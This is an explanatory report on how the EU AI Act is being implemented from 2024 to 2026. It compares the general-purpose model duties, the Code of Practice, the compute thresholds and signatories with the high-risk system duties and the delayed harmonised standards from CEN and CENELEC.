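# How fast the EU has put its AI Act into effect: general-purpose model duties and high-risk system duties, 2024 to 2026

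## The two sets of duties and the timetable set in 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets strict conditions for AI in sensitive uses, requires disclosure in some other cases and sets no specific requirements for most AI systems.

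The Commission's proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many different systems. According to the summary of *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the finished law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and GPAI models according to their capabilities.

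The AI Act's duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

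### A model and a use of it

A company that trains a large language model to answer questions, translate and write code, and sells access to it over the internet, cannot know what every customer will do with it. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) describes such a model in its recitals (the explanatory preamble) as an essential component of AI systems but not a system in itself, because it still needs further parts, such as a user interface. The company's duties begin when it places the model on the EU market, and they are the same whether customers use the model to write recipes or to rank job applicants.

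A second firm now builds a hiring tool on that model. Employers upload applications and get back a ranked list of candidates. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The tool is therefore a high-risk AI system, unless an exception in Article 6 applies. The firm that developed it is its provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. The strict rules apply because the second firm sells its tool for hiring, and they would not apply to a recipe app built on the same model.

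If the model company builds the hiring tool itself, it has both sets of duties. If the second firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it does not automatically become a model provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, so an employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may take on the full list of provider duties.

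### What model providers must do

Article 53 puts four duties on GPAI providers, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. First, a provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. Second, it must give firms that build on the model, such as the maker of the hiring tool, enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Third, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Fourth, it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

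Providers of open-source models who publish the weights, architecture and usage information are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model is classified as having systemic risk. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

Most of these duties are paperwork, and the legislators limited how closely the AI Office should check it. Under the Act's recitals, the office should monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, without reviewing that data work by work for copyright compliance.

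Models with systemic risk face more. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The recitals mention help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of human control, among other things. Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, requires providers of these models to:

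- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A company can usually tell from its own records which duties it faces. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training effort). Above 10^25 operations the Act presumes systemic risk, though the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists that threshold as under review. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they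 will. The legislators thought this workable because companies have to allocate computing power well before a large training run. Computing power is easy to count but is only a rough measure of capability. A provider may still argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

### What the high-risk duties require

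An AI system can be classed as high-risk under product law or because of its use. The first route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, already subject to the EU product legislation listed in Annex I, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (which includes the hiring tool), essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

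The duties of a hiring tool's provider begin long before the first sale. Article 9 requires it to run a risk management system throughout the tool's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 10, the data sets for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias. This matters for a hiring tool because records of past hiring may reflect the preferences of past recruiters.

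The system must also be designed to log events automatically and to let its human overseers understand its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for everything from design control to incident reporting, that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

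The provider must then show that the system meets the requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. The provider of a hiring tool does this itself by checking its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. Annex I systems follow the procedure in the relevant product law, which can involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Finally, the provider of the hiring tool signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years.

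The employer also has duties under Article 26, which the European Commission summarises in *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, and it must inform its own staff and their representatives before using the tool on staff. A public employer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 27 also requires this assessment of private bodies that provide public services and of deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

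So a single high-risk system can involve several companies, each holding part of the information. The Act requires the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. In 2026 the legislators explicitly added AI models to the supplies these agreements cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text.

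### The calendar of 2024

Article 113 staggered the Act over three years. These were the original dates, as they appear in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* and, for older models, in Article 111:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including AI literacy; bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers; rules on notified bodies, governance and penalties, except fines on GPAI providers |
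| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including duties for Annex III systems; fines on GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for Annex I systems; deadline for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

*Recital 179*, available from the Future of Life Institute, gives the legislators' reasons for the timetable. They put the model duties early because the technology and its adoption were advancing rapidly. They also applied the rules on governance and conformity assessment bodies a year before the high-risk duties that would need those bodies, so that the bodies would be operating before August 2026.

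For a year, until August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had obligations that the Commission had no power to enforce. Article 113 delayed the provision on fines until then, and the chapter containing the Commission's investigative powers took effect on the Act's general start date, also in August 2026. During that year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers. Since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

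The 2024 text treated older GPAI models and older high-risk systems differently. A GPAI model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A high-risk system on the market before the original start date of 2 August 2026 was covered only if its design changed significantly afterwards, so a private employer could have kept using an old, unaltered hiring tool indefinitely. Systems for public authorities had a final deadline in August 2030 even if they did not change.

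### What the statute leaves to others

The articles contain a great many adjectives and few numbers. Accuracy must be "appropriate", data "sufficiently representative", a training summary "sufficiently detailed", the cybersecurity of an advanced model "adequate". What error rate is appropriate for a tool that filters job applications? Article 15 gives no figure, and a single figure for hiring tools, medical devices and border checks would make little sense. Somebody has to turn the words into methods and tests, explain whom they cover, and check the results. The Act gave this work to different bodies:

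| What each set needs | GPAI models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | Codes of practice, due by 2 May 2025 | Harmonised standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, with a first deadline of April 2025 |
| Guidance | AI Office template for the training summary, needed by August 2025 | Commission guidelines on Article 6, due by 2 February 2026 |
| Supervisor | The Commission, through the AI Office | Mainly national authorities, which member states had to designate by 2 August 2025 |

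The Commission set the April 2025 deadline for standards in its request to the two standards bodies; the other dates come from the Act. The planned timetable gave providers of high-risk systems more time to prepare than it gave model providers. Model providers could expect a code three months before their duties began. Providers of Annex III systems were to have the standards about fifteen months before their duties began and the guidelines six months before.

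Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not use one must describe in its technical documentation how it has met the requirements by other means, and it bears the risk that an authority will disagree.

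A provider of a general-purpose model may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only a standard brings a presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the European Parliament notes, so no model provider could claim the presumption.

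Article 113 set fixed dates for the duties and did not make them conditional on standards or other supporting documents. A well-resourced company could build its own case for compliance without the standards, but their absence makes compliance harder in practice. In its text for the amending law, the Council of the EU (2026) described standards as the intended source of technical solutions for high-risk providers and counted their late preparation among the lessons of implementation so far. Without them, a small maker of hiring software would have to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means and hope that the national authority interprets it the same way.

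### Four questions about administrability

Administrability is the extent to which public bodies can specify, supervise and enforce a duty, and firms can comply with it, on schedule and with the institutions available. Four questions break it down:

1. Did the responsible body specify the duty in time?
2. Can firms comply?
3. Is there a supervisor?
4. Has the supervisor acted?

The first question is judged by the time between the publication of usable detail and the date the duty applies. A standard published a week before the deadline is of little help to a firm that needs a year to rebuild its data pipeline. The second question concerns the firms themselves, and the answer depends on their size, the number of suppliers and the clarity of the rule. For the third, a supervisor needs a legal mandate, staff and powers, so naming one is only a first step. An authority can act by requesting documents,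 testing a model or ordering a correction, as well as by imposing fines.

The four questions do not measure whether a duty is worth having. A check for bias in hiring data may be harder to administer than a training summary, yet protect many applicants while the summary does little for anyone's safety. Comparing the two sets of duties on the fourth question also requires care, because the Commission has had powers over model providers since August 2026, while the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The absence of fines under the high-risk duties is therefore no evidence that the national authorities have failed.

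## The Code of Practice and guidelines for general-purpose models

Article 56 of the AI Act gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have codes of practice for general-purpose models ready, three months before the model duties would start to apply. The office missed that date by 69 days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, and the other documents that model providers needed followed within about three weeks:

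| Document or decision | Date | Days before the duties applied |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 23 |
| Guidelines on who must comply | 18 July 2025 | 15 |
| Template for the training summary | 24 July 2025 | 9 |
| Confirmation that the Code is adequate | 1 August 2025 | 1 |

This was late relative to the start of the duties. A company releasing a model in early August had nine days to complete a training summary in the final format. But the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026, and by then the Code had been public for 388 days.

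### Nine months of drafting

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office called for participants to help draft the Code of Practice. Nearly a thousand joined, including model developers, firms that build on their models, rights holders, civil society groups and academics. The office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, rather than write the text itself. The participants first met in plenary on 30 September 2024. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part, also dates the start of drafting to that month.

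The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, collecting comments and revising the text after each one. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set out how they planned to take feedback in the last round, through a survey, working group meetings and workshops with model providers. Some civil society groups complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access.

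The work took 283 days from the first plenary to publication. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the safety chapter similarly count nine months from their appointment. The deadline had left only 214 days from that plenary. If the same work had begun on the day the Act entered into force, it would have ended on 11 May 2025, nine days late. So most of the delay came from the two months that passed before drafting began, and the rest from a schedule slightly too short for the method.

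After the Code was published, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess it as adequate before providers could rely on it. The Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool on 1 August (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

### The three chapters

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two offer every provider of a general-purpose model a way to meet Article 53, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third concerns only the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

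The transparency chapter includes a form in which a provider records facts such as the model's size, the origin of its training data and the energy used in training. The provider keeps the form up to date. Some entries are for firms that build on the model, while others are only for the authorities, on request. This is probably the easiest part of the Code to administer, since an official can see at once whether a company has left a field blank.

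The copyright chapter contains one commitment with five measures. Signatories draw up a copyright policy, collect only lawfully accessible content when they crawl the web, respect machine-readable opt-outs, take steps against output that infringes copyright, and name a contact to whom rights holders can complain. It is easy to check whether a company has named a contact, but deciding whether its safeguards against infringing output are good enough takes more judgement.

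The safety and security chapter has ten commitments and requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the Code as the first major effort anywhere to put high-level AI safety principles into practice for developers.

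Commitment 4, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, shows how the safety chapter works. Suppose that a company is preparing a model that might help attackers break into computer networks:

1. The company writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. For cyberattacks, the Framework defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which tiers the company would accept and why. The company sends the Framework to the AI Office under Measure 1.4.
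2. It tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with the tiers, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back the release.
3. It writes a Model Report for this particular model, with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable.
4. It sends the report to the AI Office under Measure 7.7, normally by the time it releases the model.

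Companies file both documents through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission tells them to use in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The office therefore receives each company's reasoning and supporting evidence together, in a predictable order, and can compare what different developers accept.

Each company defines its own cyber risk tiers under the Code, which contains no official figure for acceptable risk. According to the chapter's opening recitals, reproduced in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This keeps the text from going out of date, but what counts as compliance will change as testing methods do. The Code specifies the procedure in detail and leaves much of the substance to the developer's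 judgement and the AI Office's review.

The drafters could finish the code in nine months partly because leading developers already had similar procedures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. A passage in a policy document does not prove that a company does what it describes, and the comparison did not test legal compliance. The comparison does suggest that the drafters were mostly writing down and tightening existing practices.

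### What changed between drafts, and who objected

The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging and tidying, but other changes affected what companies would have to do. The drafters faced opposing pressures.

The second draft of the Code required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third only listed it as a risk for them to consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament protested that this made protection against discrimination optional. The final Code kept the mandatory list at four risks, but it also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This gives developers more discretion than a fixed list would and makes their compliance harder for the AI Office to check.

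Rights holders contested the copyright chapter. Under the third draft, developers who used data sets collected by others were to find out whether the collectors had respected opt-outs. The final text dropped this measure and narrowed the promise not to crawl piracy websites. As the law firm Freshfields noted, it added the words "at the time of web-crawling", so a site's later appearance on a piracy list would not by itself put a developer in breach. Other changes favoured rights holders, such as a new requirement, also identified by Freshfields, that the documentation of open-source models warn users against infringing uses. Still, on 30 July 2025 a broad coalition of creative-industry organisations rejected the Code, the guidelines and the template together as a missed opportunity to protect their members' work.

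Developers objected that the Code went too far. Companies disliked the safety chapter's demand for independent external evaluators, and the final version allows exceptions, for example when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Commission also promised in its guidelines to take into account that this profession is still new. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A group of European companies called for a pause in the Act itself.

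Complaints from both sides do not show that the drafters found the right balance. Rights holders wanted stronger duties to trace training data, and a developer's fear of legal uncertainty does not address that demand. Because the Code was voluntary, the drafters needed terms that most large developers would sign, which probably gave developers more leverage than rights holders had.

### The training summary

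The template for the public summary of training content is separate from the Code. Every provider must use it, whether or not it has signed the Code, because the duty comes from Article 53 of the Act.

A company uses the template to give general information about the model and its training data, list the main data sources, and describe how it processed the data. The sources include public data sets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. For content scraped from the web, a company must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

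A newspaper can use such a list to see whether a developer took a large amount of material from its site, but not which articles the developer used. A photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of small sites may learn nothing from it. The legislators had asked for a summary that was "sufficiently detailed" without being exhaustive. The template turned this into a count that a company can produce from its crawling records, which made the duty easier to administer by making the summary less informative.

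### Who counts as a provider

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. A company cannot look up either in its records, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a test meant to be simple to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

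That amount of computation is typical for training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on a large amount of data. The Commission preferred computation to a list of abilities because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily. Because the number is only a proxy, the Commission allowed exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, while a model trained with less than the threshold amount can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

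Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold because several of the small models it had used to set the first figure came from academic and non-profit researchers, who in its view did not represent the developers the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be. These counts cover models worldwide, so the number of companies with duties in the EU is smaller.

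A company must also have placed the model on the EU market. Selling access over the internet, uploading the model for download and building it into a chatbot all count. Using the model in an internal process also counts if that process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) therefore warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

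If the small firm that makes the hiring tool builds on an American model whose developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, and sells the tool there anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the provider of the model as well as the tool. The firm would then have to provide documentation on training that it did not carry out.

### A worked example

For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines give a simple approximation of training computation: six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. A token is a word or piece of a word. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

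6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This training compute is 63 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and 63% of the 10^25 threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company has the four basic duties of Article 53. It does not have to notify the Commission, and the safety and security chapter does not apply to it unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

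The guidelines allow an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be about 8.2 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. With the same number of parameters, the company would reach the threshold by training on about 24 trillion tokens.

A company must also count some computation that the formula leaves out towards the systemic-risk threshold. If it generated training text with another model and did not publish that text, it must add the computation used to generate it, including any samples it discarded. It need not add the computation used for safety tests, failed experiments or training a larger model whose answers it used to teach the smaller one. Two models with similar abilities can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold because their developers used different training methods.

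A company can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. Either way, it must document its assumptions.

### Companies that modify a model

Many firms adapt an existing model by training it further on their own data. The guidelines make such a firm the provider of the modified model if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A firm that fine-tunes it on 50 billion tokens uses about 2.1 × 10^22, one hundredth of the threshold, and would need to train on about five trillion tokens to become a provider.

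A firm above the threshold takes on duties only for its modification, so it must document the changes and summarize the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one also counts as having it, and the firm must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

A different threshold applies if the firm does not know how much computation was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. With the model in this example, a firm would cross it at about 80 billion tokens, after adding only about half a percent to the original training. A customer can therefore become a provider because the original developer gave it poor information, so customers have a reason to ask for the computation figure before they start.

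The Commission acknowledged in July 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold, and described the rule as primarily forward-looking. For now, the rule keeps most small firms out of the model duties. But a modest amount of training can change a model's behaviour in important ways, for example by weakening its safeguards, and a rule based on computation will usually not cover such changes.

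### The thresholds in 2026

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are open to revision, but in May 2026 the Commission's page for them still offered the text of 18 July 2025. The Commission can change the 10^23 threshold by revising the guidelines, but changing the 10^25 threshold, which is in the Act, requires a delegated act, secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the legislators.

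In 2025, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold for systemic risk to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who chaired one of the Code's working groups, was among the experts who supported an update. In February 2026, the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

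The Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a standard that rises over time. A company whose model has just passed 10^25 operations can therefore argue that the systemic-risk duties should not apply because the model is well behind the leaders. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

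This arrangement is sensible for a handful of such requests, but dozens would require the AI Office to assess many models one by one, removing the main advantage of a numerical threshold. The threshold has been easy to apply but has proved slow to update, even though the Commission can update it without the Parliament and the Council passing a new law.

### Who has signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's page had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

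- **US companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- **Other companies:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA have joined since the first list, which the Maltese data protection regulator (IDPC) reposted in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up* (2025). Eight small companies and organisations are no longer listed, but none of the large developers has left.

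xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter, having criticised the copyright rules as overreach. It has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta has still not signed. Nor have Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek, and no other major Chinese developer appears on the list. Their duties are the same if they place models on the EU market, but the AI Office has no shared set of commitments against which to check them. This matters more as Chinese models with downloadable weights spread, because a European firm can build on one without having any contact with its developer.

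The Code has become part of routine compliance work for the companies that signed it. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, first met at the end of January 2026 to coordinate on guidance and technical developments, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*. In July, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work corresponds to the Code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. OpenAI's own account is evidence of preparation more than of compliance.

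### What a signature does in law

Signing the Code brings a company three benefits under the guidelines. The Commission will focus on whether the company follows the Code, will trust the company more, and may count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses those benefits for that chapter.

A company that has not signed the Code must report to the AI Office how it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, so even a company that rejects the Code may end up working through it in detail. Such a company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that visible differences in how signatories and non-signatories are treated would give companies such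 as Meta a real incentive to sign. The AI Office began sending formal requests for information in August 2026.

Signing the Code does not establish that a company has complied with the Act. According to recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. By contrast, if a company follows a harmonised standard, an authority that doubts its compliance has to disprove it, as the European Commission explains in its answers on standardisation. The Code gives signatories a recognised way to argue that they comply, but it does not place the burden of proof on the Commission if the Commission disagrees. The Commission's reading of the Act is not final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

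The same law removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The legislators considered such approval unnecessary for an instrument with so little legal force. Providers can still rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board have found adequate, but the Commission can no longer use an implementing act to extend the Code beyond its signatories.

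The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. As the European Parliament notes, the Commission instead points model providers to the Code as a practical tool comparable to standards. That comparison is fair for a company trying to work out what to do, but much weaker for one that expects to end up in court.

### A commitment that still needed interpretation

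Some of the Code's wording remained unclear after companies had signed it. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk into four roles: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the risks' owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. In a large company, these roles might go to a board committee, the heads of research and product, a chief risk officer and the internal auditors. The company must describe the allocation in its Framework. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 require it to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

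The report covers all three measures but concentrates on the first, which it finds most in need of clarification. It examines the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. This is close to what a technical standard would do. Dividing responsibility among managers is a more familiar problem than measuring whether a model could help build a weapon, and companies in other industries have dealt with it for decades. Signatories received the checklist almost fifteen months after their duties began and twelve weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine them.

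## The late technical standards for high-risk systems

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took legal effect on 14 October 2026, 73 days after the duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start. It covers one of the ten areas for which the Commission had requested standards. Work on the other nine was still under way that month, according to the European Parliament.

These standards were meant to do for providers of high-risk systems roughly what the Code of Practice does for model providers. The Code took nine months to write, but a standard goes through a longer procedure in which more people can delay it.

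### From request to citation

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set only essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. For AI, the writers are two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

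1. The Commission issues a request that lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. CEN and CENELEC may decline it, and the Commission may have to revise it if the law changes.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the text in JTC 21's working groups. They need consensus, so a few unresolved disagreements can hold up a whole draft.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and vote on it. A negative vote or a pile of objections sends the experts back to the text.
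4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version, which can still fail.
5. CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard. Paperwork can cause delays even here.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and the law. If not, the standard needs revision.
7. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. The Parliament and the member states can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

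The Commission assesses each standard against a demanding checklist, which includes whether other people could reproduce its tests and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. Each standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they serve. When the Commission relied on outside consultants for these checks, standards often reached it with defects that led to rejection or further revision. For AI standards, it uses its own officials, who attend JTC 21's meetings without a vote and comment on drafts as the experts write them.

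### Two missed deadlines

The Commission issued its first request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, according to the letter opening the European Ombudsman's inquiry *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Act was still more than a year from adoption, so the request was based on the Commission's own proposal. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the standards.

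In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The following February, a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft. They found basic problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The standards were due in April 2025, but by then CEN and CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026, Kroet reports in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

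On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, M/613. The first article of the new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), sets the deadline at 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC's final report was due on the same day. The JTC 21 secretariat's slides for national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), mistakenly give the deadline as August 2026, perhaps because the high-risk duties were then due to start that month.

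When the Commission formally adopted the request, the August 2025 deadline was 69 days away, and nobody could have met it. The first public enquiry on one of the requested standards had not yet opened, and it later took 84 days. Kroet had reported the August target in the spring, so the Commission had probably settled on the date months before it adopted the request. The request remains valid until 28 February 2027. If experts are still drafting then, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

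### The fast track of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, after the second deadline had passed, the technical boards that oversee all CEN and CENELEC standards put on hold any new JTC 21 projects that did not serve the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14 to 16 October, they agreed to depart from the normal procedure, aiming to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without the formal vote if its public enquiry ended in a positive vote.

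Some of the committee's experts objected, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take their concerns into account.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures as exceptional and temporary. The working groups see each draft before the enquiry and can make final comments, while the enquiry remains open to everyone. The two organisations also say they consulted the bodies representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups.

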